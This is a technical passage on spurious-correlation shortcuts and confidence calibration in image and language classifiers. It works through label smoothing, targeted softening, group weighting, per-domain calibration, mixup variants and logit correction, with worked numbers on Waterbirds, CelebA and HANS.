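The CelebA and Waterbirds results measure accuracy. In Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the 180 blond men in the test set rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, reducing the number of errors from about 107 to about 30. Higher accuracy can narrow the group's gap between confidence and accuracy, but it doesn't measure how confident the model is in the roughly 30 errors that remain.

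A network's average confidence on its errors can rise even when it becomes less confident in each wrong answer. Suppose it misclassifies three images, with logits of −3, −1 and −0.5 towards the true label. Its average confidence on these errors is 77%. If better features add 1.5 to each logit, the network classifies the last two images correctly and misclassifies only the first, now with 82% confidence instead of 95%. The average rises from 77% to 82% because the less confident errors are gone. A fair comparison would follow the same images under both training methods.

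On CelebA, the remaining errors on blond men are "not blond" answers, which the penalty pulls towards 82% confidence on training images. It does the same to correct "not blond" answers, so lower confidence would not distinguish the errors. The additional errors on non-blond women are "blond" answers, for which the penalty allows up to 98% confidence. Spectral decoupling may therefore have replaced some confident errors on a small group with confident errors on a much larger one.

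In one experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues examined confidence when only the shortcut was present. They trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with a color that matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. They deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so no method could be expected to exceed 75% accuracy. Test accuracy was 23.7% with standard training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, although the researchers used the test conditions to tune the method.

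They then removed the digits, leaving only the colors. Both networks got 9.4% of these images right, so the penalized network had learned the shortcut too. But its average entropy was 0.41, compared with 0.00 for the standard network. If we assume natural logarithms and the same entropy on every image, confidence fell from nearly 100% to about 86%. The lower confidence allowed the shape of the digit to outweigh the color on complete images.

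This is direct evidence that a penalty can lower confidence in shortcut errors, but it does not show that the errors became easier to find. Color alone cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, though shape could on complete images. Testing whether it does would require the confidence of each right and wrong answer, not just accuracy and average entropy.

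## Penalties aimed at shortcut examples or groups

A penalty that treats every example alike applies whether a network's confidence comes from the bird or the background. Other methods use information about the shortcut to soften labels only where the shortcut already predicts them, give groups different weights, or blend images so that the background no longer predicts the label. How well these methods work depends on how good that information is.

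### Softening the labels that a shortcut predicts

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) developed a targeted penalty for language tasks, including MultiNLI, where a model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Hypotheses that share many words with their premises usually follow from them, so a model can use word overlap as a shortcut. The test set HANS contains pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

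The method uses three models. A small shortcut-only model sees just a few features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The probability it gives to the true label of a training example is β. A teacher, the language model BERT with standard training, reads the full text and gives each label k a probability p_k. The method then softens the teacher's probabilities:

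q_k = p_k^(1−β) / Σ_j p_j^(1−β).

The main model, a new copy of BERT, learns from the softened probabilities q instead of the original labels.

This is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each example, T = 1/(1 − β). At β = 0 the teacher's probabilities stay as they are, and as β approaches 1 they become equal. Here are two invented training pairs with high word overlap:

| | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
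|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-only model's probability for the true label, β | 80% | 10% |
| Temperature | 5 | 1.1 |
| Teacher's probabilities, true label first | 95%, 4%, 1% | 95%, 4%, 1% |
| Softened probabilities | 52%, 27%, 21% | 93%, 5%, 2% |

The penalty falls almost entirely on the pair that fits the shortcut. Label smoothing would soften both by the same amount.

On Waterbirds, the targeted penalty could remove nearly all the confidence that the background alone would justify. Suppose a background-only model gives 95% to the label that usually goes with the background, and the teacher gives every true label 99.3%, a logit of 5. The targets for the true label are then 56% for majority-group images and 99% for minority-group images. A network that still used only the background would do best with a confidence of 0.95 · 56% + 0.05 · 1%, or about 53%. Its best confidence would be 95% with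 ordinary labels and 90.5% with label smoothing at a = 0.1.

### Accuracy and confidence on HANS

Utama and colleagues averaged five runs of each method. The middle row shows the effect of learning from the teacher's probabilities without softening them further:

| Training | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Teacher's probabilities | 84.6% | 64.4% |
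| Teacher's probabilities, softened by β | 84.3% | 69.1% |

About 3 of the 8 points gained on HANS required no knowledge of the shortcut, and the other 5 came from the targeted softening. Accuracy improved most, from 52.7% to 66.5%, where the hypothesis was an unbroken piece of the premise, as when the premise was "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis was "The actor danced". Where the hypothesis used the premise's words in a different order, accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

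Calibration on MultiNLI also improved, with ECE falling from 9.0% to 5.4%. Product of experts, a rival method that reduces the influence of training examples the shortcut-only model can solve, did equally well on HANS (69.2%). But its ECE was 7.7%, and it lost 1.6 points of accuracy on the MultiNLI test set.

Utama and colleagues also plotted confidence on HANS pairs where the shortcut misleads because the hypothesis is a piece of the premise but does not follow from it. The main model was less confident on these pairs than ordinary BERT, and its more confident answers were more likely to be right. This is closer to direct evidence about shortcut errors than any result for an untargeted penalty on Waterbirds or CelebA. However, accuracy also rose, so the plot does not show whether the model ranked its errors better or just made fewer of them. A comparison with a temperature-scaled BERT would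 also help, since temperature scaling alone could have lowered the confidence.

### When the shortcut-only model is a poor guide

The method has no strength setting to tune, but someone has to identify the shortcut in advance. For MultiNLI, Utama and colleagues built one shortcut-only model for word overlap and another for words in the hypothesis that hint at the label, and trained a separate main model with each.

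If the chosen features miss the real shortcut, the penalty is no longer targeted. A shortcut-only model that had learned nothing would give each of the three labels a probability of one third, so every example would get the same temperature of 1.5, as with an ordinary penalty. If the chosen features include some that define the label, the method would soften the clearest examples of each class.

A very strong shortcut causes problems even when the features are right. In the Waterbirds calculation, if the bird and the background each add a fixed amount to the logit, the bird must contribute 2.5 towards the true label and the background −2.25 towards the label it usually goes with to match both targets, so the network would treat a land background as evidence against a landbird.

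Utama and colleagues found a related problem on Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to recognize questions with the same meaning. Word overlap alone is enough to classify almost 80% of the training examples correctly. The shortcut-only model assigned the true label a probability above 80% on 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% on MultiNLI, so most targets were nearly uniform and the main model learned little from them. Accuracy on true duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. On PAWS, a test set of question pairs with misleading overlap, accuracy on non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%.

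The method was more useful when 2,500 PAWS pairs were added to the training data, because a model trained with a targeted penalty still needs enough exceptions to learn from. It then reached 77.1% overall accuracy on PAWS, compared with 71.6% for standard training on the same data.

### Group weights and group-wise calibration

Brahmbhatt and colleagues apply label smoothing and focal loss with group weights. They calculate the average loss separately for two groups, such as men and women, and combine the results:

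loss = (1 − ρ) · L_0 + ρ · L_1.

At ρ = 0.5, both groups count equally, regardless of size. The value of ρ affects how much each group influences training, but not the ideal output for any example. With the label smoothing used, the ideal confidence on an unambiguous two-class example is 95% in both groups.

The choice of groups also matters. In CelebA, giving men and women equal total weight would raise the 1,387 blond men's share of the weight from 0.9% to 1.0%, because few of the men are blond. Giving equal total weight to each of the four combinations of gender and hair color would raise it to 25%.

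The researchers tested small networks on seven tables of data with between 452 and 5,278 rows, on tasks such as predicting income or reoffending. Neither group-weighted label smoothing nor group-weighted focal loss gave the lowest ECE on any of them. On five datasets the best loss was one that penalizes calibration error directly. For each group, it adds

| accuracy − mean confidence |

to the cross-entropy. A related loss did best on the other two. The improvements in ECE ranged from 12% to 26%. Fitting a separate temperature for each group after standard training improved it by at most 2.3%. Focal loss gave a worse trade-off between calibration and fairness than cross-entropy on most of the datasets.

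All these ECE figures pool the two groups, but the fairness score gives some indication of calibration within each. It compares how often a model predicts each label in each group with how often the label occurs there. Brahmbhatt and colleagues prove that a model calibrated within both groups is perfectly fair by this standard. When they chose settings for the lowest pooled ECE, fairness got worse on all seven datasets, so low pooled error was not a sign of good calibration within each group.

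Even perfect calibration within these groups would not prevent shortcut errors. On CelebA, a classifier that answered "not blond" with 98% confidence for every man would be calibrated among men but wrong with 98% confidence about every blond man.

Memorization also limits the direct penalty on calibration error. Once a network has memorized the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, its accuracy on them is 100%, so the penalty would push its confidence up toward that figure.

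### Calibration in every training domain

Calibration can reveal a shortcut if the data come from several sources and the shortcut is more reliable in some than in others. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients whose predicted probability of illness is 90%. If 85% of them are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be using something specific to the hospitals.

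Suppose two image collections are the same size, and each has equally many waterbirds and landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the images in the first collection and 80% in the second. A classifier that used only the background could give 87.5% confidence to every prediction and be calibrated on the pooled images. But it would be underconfident by 7.5 points on the first collection and overconfident by 7.5 points on the second, and no other classifier that used only the background could be calibrated on both.

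Wald and colleagues therefore require, for every training domain e and every output value v,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, domain e) = v,

where f(X) is the predicted probability that the label Y is 1. They call a feature spurious if its relation to the label changes between domains.

Their main theorem for classification covers linear classifiers and assumes that some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, while d others are spurious. Both kinds of feature are normally distributed within each class, and each label is equally common in every domain. If there are more than 2d training domains and they differ in a sufficiently general way, a classifier calibrated on all of them must give every spurious feature a weight of zero. It will then also be calibrated on new domains of this kind.

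These conditions are hard to meet. A hundred spurious features would require more than 200 domains. The theorem also assumes exact calibration, which no finite dataset can confirm, and it does not cover deep networks. The wider argument assumes there are no hidden variables and that the domain does not affect the label directly.

Calibration alone also does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that gave every patient the average rate of illness would satisfy the requirement in this theorem without telling patients apart. Wald and colleagues therefore combine an ordinary loss with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. They report better performance on unseen domains in four realistic datasets and on colored digits.

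This approach does not require identifying the shortcut, but it does require dividing the data into suitable domains. Land and water backgrounds would be a poor choice for Waterbirds, because a classifier can be calibrated on both while using the background as a shortcut, just as the classifier above is calibrated among men. Domains that all had the same 95% match between bird type and background would not expose the shortcut either.

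### Blending images to break the link

Calibration across domains needs data in which the shortcut's reliability varies. Mixing methods create such variation by choosing which images to blend. Ordinary mixup pairs images at random, and in about 90% of random Waterbirds pairs, both backgrounds match their birds. When the labels in such a pair differ, the background shows the mixing proportions as clearly as the birds do. Choosing the pairs changes this, as these blends of 70% of one image and 30% of another show:

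| Pair | "Waterbird" share of the label | Water share of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, landbird on land | 70% | 70% |
| Waterbird on water, waterbird on land | 100% | 70% |
| Waterbird on land, landbird on land | 70% | 0% |

Blending an image of a waterbird on water with one of a waterbird on land changes the background but not the label. If the blending proportions vary evenly from 0 to 100%, and landbirds are blended the same way, the background averages half water for both kinds of bird and no longer predicts the label. Blending a waterbird with a landbird on the same type of background changes only the bird and the label, so the background can't explain the difference in label.

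LISA uses both kinds of chosen pair, which requires labels for every group. *Just Mix Once* (Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues, 2022) blends only images that share a label. If group labels are missing, it trains a network briefly and treats the misclassified images as the minority group. It then blends each of these with a correctly classified image of the same class.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar method, group mixup. It identifies minority examples with a second network whose loss encourages it to rely on the shortcut. The minority image always makes up at least half of the blend. The table gives the worst-group accuracy reported in the two papers. The standard networks in Liu and colleagues' comparison scored 62.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA.

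| Method | Training groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Not used | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Mix Once | Inferred | 88.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Group mixup with logit correction | Inferred | 90.5% | 88.1% | – |
| Just Mix Once | Known | 90.5% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| LISA | Known | 89.2% | 89.3% | – |
| Group DRO | Known | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

These gains don't come from discouraging confidence, because a blend of two waterbirds keeps the full label "waterbird" and the loss still falls as confidence approaches 100%. Only LISA's blends of a waterbird with a landbird have softened labels.

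Inferring the groups from early mistakes works only if the network learns the shortcut first. Otherwise, the images it gets wrong may just be blurred or mislabeled. Giannone and colleagues also need group labels for a small validation set, and they found that results were sensitive to the blending proportions. If every training image fits the shortcut, the method cannot be used because there are no exceptions to blend.

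### Subtracting the shortcut from the logits

The other half of Liu and colleagues' method, logit correction, acts on confidence directly. During training, it adds the logarithm of each group's share of the data to the corresponding logit:

corrected logit for label k = f_k + ln P(k, background).

In the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by about 62 to 1, so the correction adds ln 62, or 4.1, to the log-odds of "landbird" on every land background. A probability of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.9. For a waterbird on land to get 95% on the correct class, the network's own logit must therefore favour "waterbird" by 2.9 + 4.1 = 7.0. A landbird on land can get 95% even if the network's own logit favours "waterbird" by 1.2.

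The head start is removed at test time. In the earlier example of a waterbird too blurred to recognize on a land background, a network that fitted the corrected loss perfectly would give "landbird" a probability of 50% instead of 98%, because the correction has already accounted for everything the background contributes. Uniform shrinkage cannot produce this kind of change.

This approach depends on good estimates of the group shares, which Liu and colleagues take from the shortcut-reliant network. If the estimated ratio were 9 to 1 instead of 62 to 1, confidence in the error would still be 87%.

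Liu and colleagues tested group mixup and the correction separately and together on photographs of faces, where the label was age, the shortcut was gender, and exceptions made up 0.5% of the training data. Minority-group accuracy was 56.9% with neither, 63.2% with group mixup, 66.5% with the correction and 69.7% with both. On Waterbirds and colored digits, standard training gave the majority larger training margins than the minority, and group mixup and the correction each reversed this. These margins measure how securely the network fits its training images, not how confident it is when it misclassifies new ones.

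### Better accuracy for blond men, worse calibration

Yang and colleagues included LISA in their benchmark, which makes it possible to compare its effects on the worst group and on pooled calibration:

| Dataset and method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 84.1% | 69.1% | 12.9% |
| Waterbirds, LISA | 92.8% | 88.7% | 5.4% |
| CelebA, standard | 95.1% | 62.6% | 3.3% |
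| CelebA, LISA | 92.6% | 86.5% | 7.7% |
| CivilComments, standard | 85.4% | 63.7% | 8.1% |
| CivilComments, LISA | 82.7% | 73.7% | 11.7% |

LISA raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but reduced expected calibration error (ECE) only on Waterbirds. Misleading backgrounds are common enough in the Waterbirds test set that LISA also raised average accuracy there.

On CelebA, the gain affects very few images. If blond men were the worst group under standard training, LISA reduced the errors on them from about 67 to at most 24. Over the whole test set, it made about 500 more errors than standard training. Many of these were non-blond people labeled "blond", and the share of "blond" predictions that were wrong rose from about 24% to 35%.

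Balancing groups can also distort probabilities. If training makes blond and non-blond people seem equally common, a network may give an ambiguous portrait a 50% chance of showing blond hair, when the true chance is about 13%, the share of blond people in the test set. This may explain why the pattern extends well beyond LISA. Ten of the 20 methods in the benchmark have a worst-group accuracy above 80% on CelebA, and all ten have an ECE of at least 5.8%. MMD, which is designed to make a network's features similar across groups, has an ECE of 3.6% but a worst-group accuracy of only 24.4%.

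Anyone who chose between these methods by pooled ECE would therefore reject the ones that help blond men most. The figures do not show how confident LISA is in its remaining errors on blond men, because those errors are too few to affect the ECE noticeably.

### Looking for shortcut errors through uncertainty

Recent work tries to find the exceptions without group labels by measuring uncertainty. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, retrain a network's last layer to output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes. Its probabilities and its uncertainty u are

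p_k = (e_k + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ_j (e_j + 1).

With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 50% and u is 1. With evidence of 18 for one class and 0 for the other, the probabilities are 95% and 5% and u is 0.1. The loss also penalizes evidence, which discourages confidence on all examples alike.

The next step retrains the last layer on held-out images. Each image that the network classified correctly gets a weight of 1, and each misclassified image gets a weight of u. Ye and colleagues intend this to emphasize uncertain mistakes, but u can never exceed 1, so by this formula no mistake counts for more than a correct answer. With two classes, u is also at most 2 · (1 − confidence), so the errors that the network makes most confidently because of a shortcut would have the least influence. For example, a waterbird on land that the network misclassified with 95% confidence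 would get a weight of 0.1 or less.

The method nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.2% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.4% on CelebA. Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from the held-out images themselves, because they show each kind of bird equally often on land and water. In an experiment with colored digits, Ye and colleagues plotted uncertainty for each test image and found that it was a good indicator of which images belonged to the minority groups. That supports using uncertainty to find unusual examples, but it would miss those on which the network is confidently wrong.

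Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, change the training data instead. They automatically find features that predict the answers without determining them, then have a language model rewrite examples until each answer is about equally common for every value of these features. In a positive film review, for instance, "remembering" might become "cannot forget", which adds a negation but keeps the review positive.

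They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten data and plotted the probability it gave to the right answer on HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the right answer a low probability on many of these pairs, so it was confidently wrong. This happened on far fewer pairs after fine-tuning on the rewritten data. Accuracy on HANS as a whole rose from 69.4% to 72.3%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.3% to 83.8%.

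The plot shows that a model can make fewer confident shortcut errors without any penalty on confidence. It combines errors that the model corrected with errors that it still makes but with less confidence, so it does not show how confident the model is in its remaining errors. The method depends on the automatic search, since any shortcut the search misses stays in the data. Sun and colleagues could not apply the method to open-ended dialogue, which has no standard answer from which to identify shortcuts.
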